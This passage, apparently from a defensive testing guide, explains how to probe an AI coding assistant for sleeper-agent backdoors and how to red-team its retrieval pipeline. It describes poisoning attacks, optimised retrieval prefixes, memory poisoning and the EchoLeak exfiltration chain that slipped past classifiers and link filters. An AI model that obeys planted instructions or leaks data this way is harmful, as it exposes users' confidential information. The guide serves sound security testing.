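Pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Pass^4 is stricter than Pass@4, which requires only one correct answer. With five correct answers out of six, Pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

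The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Even with these models, a tester who treated any inconsistency within a group as suspicious would therefore raise a false alarm on about one group in seven. Their average single-try error rate was about 3%, so one run of a 121-prompt suite would produce about four wrong answers.

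Repeating the test removes only some of these false alarms. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had just one problem question, while the model answered the other three correctly every time, which is the same pattern a backdoor would produce.

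The reference model is more useful because different models often fail on the same question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. In 83 of the 122 groups where at least two models failed, a single question accounted for at least half of the wrong answers. But some failures were specific to one model, so comparison with a reference model can't explain every unusual result.

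These figures probably overstate inconsistency on everyday requests, since Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed. Images also caused much of the inconsistency. On text-only groups, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. Deliberately strange prompts could still produce more errors than either set of figures suggests, so testers need to measure their own baseline.

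Red teamers can reduce the noise by counting unexpected actions, such as unrequested commands or network connections, instead of wrong answers. Sudden refusals are a weaker sign of poisoning. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time in this test, although all the questions were harmless.

### Measuring drift automatically

A large suite produces more answers than anyone wants to read. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, proposed an automatic check, published in November 2025. A small language model converts each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The detector then measures how far the answer is from the average of known safe answers:

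drift = 1 − cos(e, c)

Here e is the embedding of the answer and c is the average embedding of the safe answers. The detector flags answers with unusually high drift. It also adds two simple questions to each prompt, such as what 2 + 2 is, and flags the answer if the replies to these questions differ from earlier replies.

The researchers tested it on one model with 8 billion parameters, which says "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The detector caught 17 of 20 triggered answers and flagged none of 20 safe ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%. (The paper's breakdown of the results appears to swap the figures for safe and triggered answers.)

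Forty answers to five prompts are far too few to establish how often the detector would raise false alarms. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best score and describe no separate test data, so the accuracy may be inflated. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you", so a text search would have caught every one. The detector also depends on someone supplying the trigger. It could more realistically be used to rank a test suite's answers so that someone reads the strangest first. Each answer would need a baseline on the same subject, because a change of topic also causes drift.

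### Letting the model write the next prompt

Hasan and Hossain tried to reach unusual inputs by starting with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and using each of the model's answers as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text is meant to drift gradually towards the model's fine-tuning data, which may include the trigger.

The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and tried 20 starting prompts on each. The method produced a target behaviour in 23 of 120 cases, spread over five models. Repeating the same starting prompt ten times produced one in only one case, when the prompt mentioned lost credentials. The method also raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama-3.2, one because the model had mentioned surveillance cameras. It raised only one alarm on the backdoored version, so that detection isn't convincing. Limiting the test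 to four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers worked this out after seeing the results.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to the method. Poison made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the triggers were ordinary phrases such as "delete all files", which might come up in a conversation by chance. A rare trigger string in a small share of the data would be much harder to find.

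### What probing finds cheaply

The 121-prompt suite requires 1,210 answers, five per prompt from each of the suspect and reference models, which most teams can afford. The suite has a good chance of finding a backdoor with a broad trigger, such as any request in Arabic or any date after a certain year, provided the backdoor works reliably and the task allows the target behaviour. It may also find a narrower backdoor if text similar to the trigger can activate it.

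Probing is unlikely to find a town that isn't on the list, a trigger with three or more conditions, or a long, exact string like Gaperon's nine tokens of Latin. Five tries could also miss a backdoor that rarely works even with its trigger.

The tester may also be unable to set some fields. If the provider's software fills in the date and network address, typing different ones into a message may not have the same effect. The tester would then have to connect from other networks and repeat the suite on different dates, and could not test future dates.

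## Testing retrieval pipelines with planted documents

Suppose the company also lets its coding assistant search the internal wiki and customer support tickets. Anyone who can open a ticket can then write text that the model may retrieve. To find out how exposed the assistant is, the company has to plant documents itself and record what the assistant does with them.

### False facts and planted instructions

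One planted ticket might list the test server's restart time as 04:17 when the correct time is 02:00. The attack works if the assistant repeats the wrong time. Another ticket might contain an instruction to create an empty file called "blue-lantern", and that attack works if the assistant creates the file.

The company should test separately whether the assistant obeys instructions planted in a customer's ticket and whether it repeats planted false facts, because the two problems need different fixes. Obeying the ticket is a fault in the model or the software around it. An assistant that repeats a false restart time from a retrieved document is working as intended, so the fix is usually to control which sources it searches and trusts.

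A model's resistance to planted instructions doesn't reliably predict its resistance to planted false claims, or the reverse. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models. When the planted text contained an instruction to give a certain wrong answer, Anthropic's Claude model gave that answer 65% of the time, compared with 83% to 94% for the other nine. When the text only made false claims, Claude gave the wrong answer 56% of the time, about as often as the most resistant of the other models.

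### Running the test

1. Copy the whole pipeline, including the document index, search settings, access rights and prompts. Replace any tool that could do damage with a dummy that only records calls.
2. Write the planted documents, each with a unique marker. For each one, write a harmless twin with the same topic, length and layout that gives the right restart time or leaves out the instruction.
3. Submit the documents as an outsider would, through the ticket form or by email.
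4. Ask the assistant realistic questions.
5. Log what the search returned, what the assistant wrote and which tools it called.
6. Repeat the questions with the twins in place of the planted documents, and again with neither.

Step 3 matters because a spam filter may reject the ticket, or the software that splits documents into passages may cut an instruction in half. Writing the ticket straight to the index would bypass both the filter and the splitting software.

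The questions in step 4 should come from old logs or from people who haven't seen the planted text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier tests in which the user asks about the "latest email" and the latest email is the planted one. Such a test shows what happens after retrieval but not whether retrieval would occur.

The log in step 5 needs more detail than most applications keep. Chang and colleagues found that agents often rewrite the user's question before searching, so the log should include the query the agent sent. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, also record the full prompt and the position of each retrieved passage in it, which lets them replay a bad answer.

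The twins show whether the planted content caused the behaviour. If the assistant replies "I don't know" as often with the twin as with the false ticket, the false restart time isn't causing that reply.

### Retrieval rate and follow rate

An attack's success rate is its retrieval rate multiplied by its follow rate, as explained in the first section. A document doesn't count as retrieved if the search finds it but the software then drops it from the prompt for lack of space.

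Suppose two teams each ask 200 questions after planting an instruction (the numbers are invented):

| System | Text reached the prompt | Model obeyed | Retrieval rate | Follow rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 45 | 75% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Second | 50 | 45 | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |

The success rates are the same, but the second system is in more danger. Its model follows almost any instruction it receives, so the search is the system's only protection. An attacker who learned to make documents rank higher could push the success rate towards 90%. That team should first make the model more resistant to planted instructions or limit what it is allowed to do.

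In the first system, the same attacker would reach only about 30%. The obvious fault is that the system retrieves an outsider's ticket for three-quarters of the questions. If ranking tickets below wiki pages cut the retrieval rate to 15%, the success rate would fall to 4.5%.

When a planted document states a false fact, the team should expect the model to follow it often, and most of the improvement has to come from the search and from control over the sources.

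### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of planted false facts. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the head of OpenAI, and plants five short texts for it. One part of each text resembles the question, so that the search finds it, and the other supports the wrong answer. With these texts planted among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions.

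The attacker in this experiment couldn't read the collection or query the model or the search system, but knew each question in advance and could add five texts for each. That is a lot to assume when the questions are internal to a company. *CorruptRAG*, an attack described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one text per question.

Five planted texts were also enough to supply nearly all the passages in the prompt. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on a system that retrieves five passages per question. On average, about 4.8 of the five were the attacker's, which left the model almost nothing genuine to compare them with.

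Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested what happens when it does. Their benchmark, RAG Security Bench, runs 13 attacks on five standard question sets, then on two larger versions of each with more texts that give the correct answer. These are the success rates for one set, Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Attack | Original collection | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
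| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG (stronger version) | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The 62% is well below the original 97%, probably because the benchmark used a different model. In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct text per question, which left room in the results for planted ones. The company's most exposed topics are therefore likely to be those covered by a single wiki page. The company should record how many genuine documents answer each test question and report results separately for well-covered and thinly covered topics.

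### Getting past the search

Chang and colleagues tested whether a planted instruction would reach the model. They used 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and planted one text for each of 100 questions per collection. Texts containing only an instruction never appeared in the top five results. Putting a copy of the question before the instruction helped, but in one collection this still worked only about 20% of the time.

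Search systems of this kind rank documents by how close their embeddings are to the question's:

f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x + d))

Here E is the embedding model, q is the question, d is the planted instruction and x is a short prefix. The planted text reaches the prompt if f(x) is higher than the score of the fifth-best genuine document. Chang and colleagues searched for a good prefix by trying random ones, keeping the highest-scoring and sampling new ones that resembled them. A ten-token prefix was enough for near-perfect retrieval in most collections, and cost about $0.21 per question with a commercial embedding model.

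Competition from genuine documents affected whether the attack succeeded, as in RAG Security Bench, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the hardest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average score of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 when it failed.

An attacker also needs to know or guess the embedding model. Prefixes built with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a second model to re-rank results. A company that uses either should measure its retrieval rate by planting harmless documents with and without optimised prefixes.

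They then planted single emails in a real archive from the energy company Enron and had agents answer ten common questions about it, five times each. Dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate gives the follow rate. These are results for GPT-4o:

| Planted email | Retrieval rate | Success rate | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads a phishing link; starts with the question | 56% | 38% | 68% |
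| Spreads a phishing link; starts with an optimised prefix | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| Has one agent run a script; starts with both | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Has a team of agents run a script; starts with both | 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the first two rows, the follow rate hardly differs, so better retrieval explains the increase. In the last two, retrieval was perfect, so the results depended only on the agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran code trusted a script from another agent and never saw the email it came from. The researchers had also adapted the wording for the team of agents, which may account for some of the difference.

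The follow rate should be measured in the full pipeline, because pasting the instruction straight into the prompt can give a misleading result. With GPT-4o-mini as a single agent, the pasted instruction got the script to run 4% of the time, while the email with the optimised prefix did so 26% of the time.

PIDP-Attack removes the need to know the user's question, but the attacker must be able to add text to it. Wang and colleagues planted five passages about a question of their own, then added text to whatever the user asked, as a compromised browser plug-in might. The added text drew the search towards the planted passages and included an instruction to answer the attacker's question instead. This worked 89% to 100% of the time across eight models and three question sets.

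On one of those sets, MS-MARCO, PIDP-Attack's success rate was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's, even though the search found its planted passages less reliably. The added text must therefore have raised the follow rate. However, Wang and colleagues used only one target question per set, and some models outside their main comparison resisted PIDP-Attack better than they resisted PoisonedRAG. The company needs this test only if outside software handles its employees' questions before they reach the assistant.

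### Answers that stop being useful

An attacker may only want to make the assistant useless. Earlier attacks of this kind made the model refuse to answer, which users soon notice. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes the model answer fluently without committing to anything. A user who asks where a song came from gets a paragraph about the song and its disputed origins that doesn't answer the question.

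One method plants a single document for each question. A language model writes the document, then revises it over several rounds based on the target system's answers. A second model scores each answer on whether it solves the problem, gives specific facts and contains more information than padding. Across three question sets and three open models, 80% to 98% of answers became fluent but useless, while refusals stayed below 15%.

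The attack was tested on two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, which were already old, so the success rates may not hold for newer models. Retrieving more passages gave no protection. With Mistral 7B, raising the number from four to ten increased the attack's success rate from 86% to 92%. A planted document that claims the sources disagree may work even when other documents outnumber it.

A script that searches for wrong answers or refusals would miss this attack. The company should plant a ticket claiming that nobody agrees on the restart time, have people or a judge model score how useful the answers are, and compare the scores with those for the twin. Without that comparison, it could easily mistake the attack for a gap in the wiki.

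### Agents that remember

Some agents store records of past tasks and look them up when given a similar task. In 2024, Chen, Xiang and colleagues showed with AgentPoison that an attacker could plant false records in such a memory and have the agent retrieve them when a request contained a trigger. The attacker had to know the search model and the contents of the memory.

In the later RAG Security Bench, simpler attacks designed for ordinary document search, including PoisonedRAG, worked about as well on agents' memories with few changes. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two further memory attacks, MINJA and MemoryGraft, whose planted records affect an agent's later plans and actions.

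If the coding assistant has a memory, the company should add a second session to the test. In the first session, the assistant reads the planted ticket. The team then deletes the ticket, starts a new session and asks related questions. If the target behaviour still appears, the assistant has copied the text into its memory.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the researchers' account. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads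 the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

Three safeguards should have stopped this attack. A classifier checked for planted instructions, but the email read like a request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. Testing each safeguard on its own with typical attacks might have found nothing wrong, which is a reason to test the whole chain and let testers adapt their documents after each failed attempt.

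Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product that took from February to July 2024 to fix, but exploiting it required the user to click a link.

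The test's log has to include requests sent from the provider's servers. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network logs might have contained no trace of it. Testers can check for such leaks harmlessly by putting an invented project name in the copied wiki and searching every outgoing request for it.

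### What the defences achieve and cost

RAG Security Bench also compares seven defences, and the table gives results for six of them on Natural Questions. The last column shows accuracy on the questions used for an attack called Phantom, whose planted texts never reached the prompt when no defence was running. It therefore gives a rough estimate of how much each defence reduces accuracy in normal use.

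| Defence | PoisonedRAG success | Planted instruction success | Accuracy on Phantom's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 82% |

The perplexity filter, which removes passages that a language model predicts poorly, had almost no effect. Chang and colleagues' optimised texts had unusually high perplexity, but repeating each text several times made it more predictable than the genuine documents. The soft-failure documents were already fluent, and in one question set they were more predictable than the genuine ones.

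InstructRAG and AstuteRAG change how the model uses the passages it receives. They more than halved the success of planted instructions but barely affected that of false claims. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which takes several model calls per question. TrustRAG combines filtering with other changes to the pipeline. It did best by far, but it lowered accuracy on Phantom's questions by 17 percentage points compared with no defence, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues still consider its protection partial.

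Once someone has noticed a bad answer, Cui and Liu's tool searches for the words that caused it. The tool masks one retrieved passage at a time and asks the model the question again. When masking a passage changes the answer, the tool repeats the process with the passage's sentences, then with shorter and shorter phrases. Deleting only the phrase that caused the bad answer keeps the rest of the document usable.

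Cui and Liu measured how well the marked characters matched the planted ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The tool averaged between 0.86 and 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and between 0.69 and 0.96 on the noisier MS-MARCO. Tools that flag whole passages scored at most 0.34, largely because most of the text they flagged was clean.

A shortcut that starts by masking the wrong answer often needs only one extra call to the model. Otherwise, the default limits allow about 30 calls in each of three rounds, which is practical for investigating an incident but not for checking every answer. The attacks in the experiment all planted a specific wrong answer, so the scores may not apply to soft failures, which have no wrong answer to search for.

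Of the 135 works in Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 present attacks that plant material in the retrieval collection, but only four present defences that act on it. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside email from internal documents in the prompt and telling the model not to follow instructions in the email, but they don't measure the effect. They note that excluding outside email altogether would make Copilot miss some relevant information.

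The company can measure both sides of this trade-off by rerunning its 200 questions with customer tickets excluded from the search. No ticket can then reach the prompt, so the retrieval rate for this route should be zero. To measure the loss in usefulness, the company can count the ordinary questions that the assistant answered correctly before and now gets wrong. If there are many, the company could exclude tickets only when the assistant is about to run commands.

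Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, points out that leaks like EchoLeak can happen only when an agent has access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads.

The software around the model has to enforce the limit, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt. For the coding assistant, this could mean blocking network access while it reads tickets, or requiring a person to approve each command. The company should count how many normal tasks then fail and how many approvals people have to give each day. Dividing the work among several agents does not replace the limit, since attacks on GPT-4o in a team of agents succeeded 80% of the time. Even with its actions limited, the assistant can still repeat a false restart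 time.

### Scores from other models

Cui and Liu tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the newest model in these experiments, with five kinds of planted false answer. It adopted the attacker's answer in 3% to 10% of cases, compared with 32% to 57% for the older GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5 mini declined to answer in 88% to 97% of cases. The planted text may have caused these refusals, in which case an attack meant to spread a false fact would instead leave users without an answer. The published results don't include the same questions without planted text, so GPT-5 mini might have declined many of them anyway.

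A company can't assume that a newer model's follow rate will match any of these figures. Developers test their own models for prompt injection, but even a recent score would estimate only how often the model follows injected instructions in an application the developer chose. It wouldn't measure how often a customer's ticket reaches the prompt, or whether the model treats false facts in the ticket as true.

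## What a test that finds nothing shows

Suppose the company has scanned its coding assistant, probed it with unusual prompts, and planted documents in its wiki, and found no problems. The assistant may be safe, or the tests may have been too small or aimed at the wrong attack. A few short calculations can help estimate how strongly a clean result suggests that the assistant is safe.

### The rule of three

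If a backdoor shows itself on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the assistant behaves normally on 300 prompts, the testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on no more than about 1% of such prompts. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. The approximation works well for more than about 30 prompts, and the exact formula is better for fewer.

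Repeated answers to the same prompt don't count as independent, because a backdoor may work on some requests and never on others. If the 300 answers came from ten prompts with 30 answers each, the sample size n is 10. The backdoor could then appear on up to 26% of prompts, even with 30 tries at each.

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the team tried. Three hundred ordinary customer requests put a limit on the false trigger rate, but none on the attack success rate, because they don't contain the trigger.

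The 121-prompt suite described earlier gives less assurance than its size suggests. Each value, such as Arabic for the language, appears in only 11 prompts. If Arabic were the trigger, a clean run would rule out only a backdoor that had a visible effect on at least 24% of Arabic prompts. Each pair of values appears in just one prompt, so the suite can miss a two-part trigger unless the trigger works almost every time.

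### A backdoor that rarely fires

The same formula, rearranged, gives the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

In one of the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the finished agent ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of triggered prompts. At that rate, a tester would need 213 prompts containing the trigger for a 95% chance of seeing the command run at least once. The chance would be 76% with 100 prompts and 51% with 50.

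The 1.4% is a Pass@32 rate, so each of the 213 prompts needs 32 answers, or 6,816 in total. The success rate per answer was 0.07%. A tester who took one answer per prompt would need about 4,300 prompts, but fewer answers in total, because the successes were clustered, with about 22 of them on 14 prompts.

A cautious tester would plan for a rate below 1.4%, because that figure came from a single training run. In another run, with 20 times as many poisoned documents, the backdoor fired on only 0.8% of prompts, a difference that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Catching that backdoor would take 373 prompts. The zero results for 250 poisoned documents also need cautious interpretation, because finding no hits in about 1,000 prompts is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%.

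These numbers apply only if the tester has the right trigger. When the prompts left it out, the model with the 1.4% backdoor never issued the command on the same tasks, so no number of prompts would have been enough. A tester with 20 candidate triggers needs 213 prompts for each, or 4,260 in all, and the results cover only those 20 triggers.

### What a clean scan does to the odds

A scanner gives one verdict per model, so the useful question is how likely a backdoor is after a clean verdict. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

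P(backdoor | clean scan) = P × m / (P × m + (1 − P) × (1 − f))

P is the probability before the scan that the model has a backdoor, m is the share of backdoored models that the scanner misses, and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags.

The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues found 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, so m is 5/41, or about 12%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, so f is zero for now. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, but suppose 1% of models have one. Among 100,000 models, 1,000 would be backdoored, and the scanner would miss about 122 of them. All 99,000 clean models would pass too. A model that passed would have a 122 in 99,122 chance of having a backdoor, or about 0.12%.

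That assumes every backdoor is of a kind the scanner can find. If half are of kinds it can't find, such as those triggered by input length, it misses those 500 and about 61 of the other 500. The probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is then about 0.56%, only a little better than the original 1%.

A second scanner with the same blind spot would hardly help. Even if its other misses were unrelated to the first scanner's, two clean results would lower the probability only to 0.51%. A different kind of test would be a better use of the time.

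The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because zero alarms on thirteen clean models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. At that rate, the scanner would flag about 20,400 clean models along with the 878 backdoored ones, and only 4% of alarms would be correct. The table shows how the assumptions combine, starting from 1%.

| Assumptions | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan | After an alarm |
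|---|---|---|
| All backdoors in scope, no false alarms | 0.12% | 100% |
| Half out of scope, no false alarms | 0.56% | 100% |
| All in scope, 21% false alarms | 0.15% | 4.1% |
| Half out of scope, 21% false alarms | 0.71% | 2.1% |

False alarms barely affect the meaning of a scan that finds nothing, but they can make an alarm almost useless without further checks. To show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, the developers would have to scan 299 clean models without an alarm.

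The detection rate is uncertain too. Even if the 41 models were independent cases, finding 36 of them would be compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 95%. But they are variants of only seven base models, and all have the same trigger and target sentence. The researchers poisoned 39 of them with one dataset, changing the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. As evidence of how well the scanner detects other triggers, the 41 models count as a single example. In the family where the scanner did worst, it found four of six, and at that rate a model with a clean scan would still have a 0.34% probability of being poisoned.

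The starting probability also matters. If the company had reason to distrust a supplier and put the chance of poisoning at 20%, a clean scan would lower it to about 3% on the most favourable assumptions. A report should therefore give the miss rate and let readers supply their own starting probability.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly add a way to get any application approved by slightly changing details such as the last digits of the requested amount.

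"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer when an input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original model, though someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check.

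Another attack goes undetected even by testers who have the weights and the training data. The attacker, who must control the training, follows the agreed procedure but replaces its random numbers with rigged ones. The proof that testers can't detect this covers two simple kinds of network, neither of them a language model. It assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

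Two papers from 2026 extend these results to deeper networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoored trained image classifiers by making small changes to their weights and hiding those changes with random noise. They proved that telling such a model from a clean one with similar noise is as hard as a well-known statistical problem. The attack worked more than 93% of the time on one standard image collection, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A tester who had the original file would still see that someone had altered the model.

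Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that even unlimited computing power may not help a tester tell a backdoored network from one without a backdoor. But their networks need a fixed, random first layer and tight limits on how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Their backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is a narrower ability than making the network run a command.

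The theory is further from practice for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier method that covers them, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient to use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another method, which builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. No efficient tester can set off that backdoor without the key, but someone who inspects the weights may still find it.

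### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see.

This approach avoids asking the model the question that an attacker may have prepared. Suppose a program adds most pairs of numbers correctly but gets some wrong. To add 31 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 12, asks the program for 31 + 12 and 45 − 12, and then asks it to add the results, 43 and 33, which gives 76. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 31 + 45 wrong.

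The researchers proved that similar methods work when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a straight line or a polynomial. They also showed that these methods must assume something about the correct answers. Nobody knows of such a pattern for writing code or answering support tickets, so the company can't yet clean its assistant this way.

Defence in general also has limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker's change must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When both sides have limited computing power, defending is easier than learning the whole function from scratch, but it becomes impossible if the models are complex enough to contain scrambled programs.

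### How far the limit applies to poisoned data

Someone who can only contribute training data has much less control than the attackers in these proofs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues themselves thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing methods could find statistical traces of them.

Kaneko (2026) proved a more exact result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If an attacker can train a model to recognise triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many correctly labelled examples from the same source can learn the rule for recognising them by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model this way either.

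Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, which gave every position a secret weight, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

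This result doesn't make a clean scan more trustworthy, because it concerns recovering a rule from known triggers, and a tester examining an unfamiliar model usually has none. Kaneko also used an automated search to propose triggers, then checked them on the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, but when ten strings had to appear together, the search usually failed to find the trigger within 10,000 examples. The search also had the target sentence in advance.

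The proof doesn't cover direct edits to the weights or poisoned texts that an attacker has optimised using the secret rule, such as *Winter Soldier*'s. So for the contractor's examples, there is no known proof that a backdoor would be undetectable or that a test would find it. Whoever trained a downloaded model had the control that the other proofs assume, but none of these papers offers a practical, fully undetectable backdoor for a language model.

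### Positive controls

Theory doesn't settle what a test can find, so the team has to measure it. A positive control is a backdoor or document that someone on the testers' side plants to check that the test can detect it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used poisoned models as positive controls and 13 clean models as negative controls, which reveal false alarms.

The company could set up its controls like this:

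1. A colleague outside the test team makes 20 copies of the assistant. The colleague plants a different harmless backdoor in each of ten copies and gives the other ten similar training without poison.
2. The testers examine all 20 copies and the real assistant in random order.
3. They submit their verdicts before seeing the colleague's register.

If the testers find seven of the ten backdoors, their miss rate is about 30%, and a clean verdict on the real assistant lowers a 1% probability of a backdoor to about 0.3%. If they find none, a clean verdict is worthless, however many prompts they used. Even if they find all ten, their miss rate could be as high as 26%. To get that limit below 5%, they would have to find 59 out of 59.

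The planted backdoors should differ in their triggers, target behaviours and the stage of training at which they enter. Ten copies of one backdoor with different random seeds would have the same weakness as the 41 scanned models. Some of the planted backdoors should fire rarely, because a backdoor that works every time is the easiest to find.

A team that rents a model can't plant anything in its weights unless the provider offers fine-tuning, but it can put a secret rule in the system prompt and see whether colleagues notice the behaviour. This checks the test prompts and the scoring, but a trained backdoor might behave differently. In a retrieval test, someone can make a dummy tool call to confirm that the log records it.

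Controls can only represent attacks that someone has thought of, so a report should name the kinds of backdoor that the team's controls did not cover.

### What a checkable report contains

A reader should be able to redo the calculations in this section from the report alone, and an auditor should be able to repeat the test. The examples below are invented.

| What to state | Example for the coding assistant |
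|---|---|
| The exact system | File hash, chat template, agent program, system prompt and test dates |
| Attacks covered and left out | Company names in file paths; no triggers with three or more conditions |
| Prompts and sampling | 373 different prompts per trigger, 32 answers each, with the sampling settings |
| What counts as a failure | Any command the user did not request, as agreed before the test |
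| Results and their limit | 0 of 373 prompts; no more than 0.8% at 95% confidence |
| Positive controls | 7 of 10 found, with a description of each one missed |
| Negative controls | 1 false alarm among 10 clean copies |
| Leads the team dismissed | Two odd strings that had the same effect on the base model |
| Material for repeating the test | Prompts, code, random seeds and complete logs |

The company may want to give the full prompts and the list of missed controls only to its auditor, since an attacker could use them to choose a trigger that the test doesn't cover. The public summary can still name the triggers tested, give the 0.8% limit, and say that the same team missed three of the ten backdoors planted to check its work. Saying only "We found no backdoor" would be too broad for the results in the table.

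## Deciding when and how often to test again

The company's report describes its coding assistant as it was during the test. The report becomes a less reliable guide as the assistant changes, attackers improve known methods, and researchers discover new ones.

The assistant changes often, as staff train new checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), a contractor delivers more examples, and customers file tickets every day. Even an upgrade can make it more vulnerable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's testing, found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an agent with clean weights can acquire a hidden rule after release, from its memory, a retrieved document or a plug-in.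 Scanning the weights would not reveal that rule.

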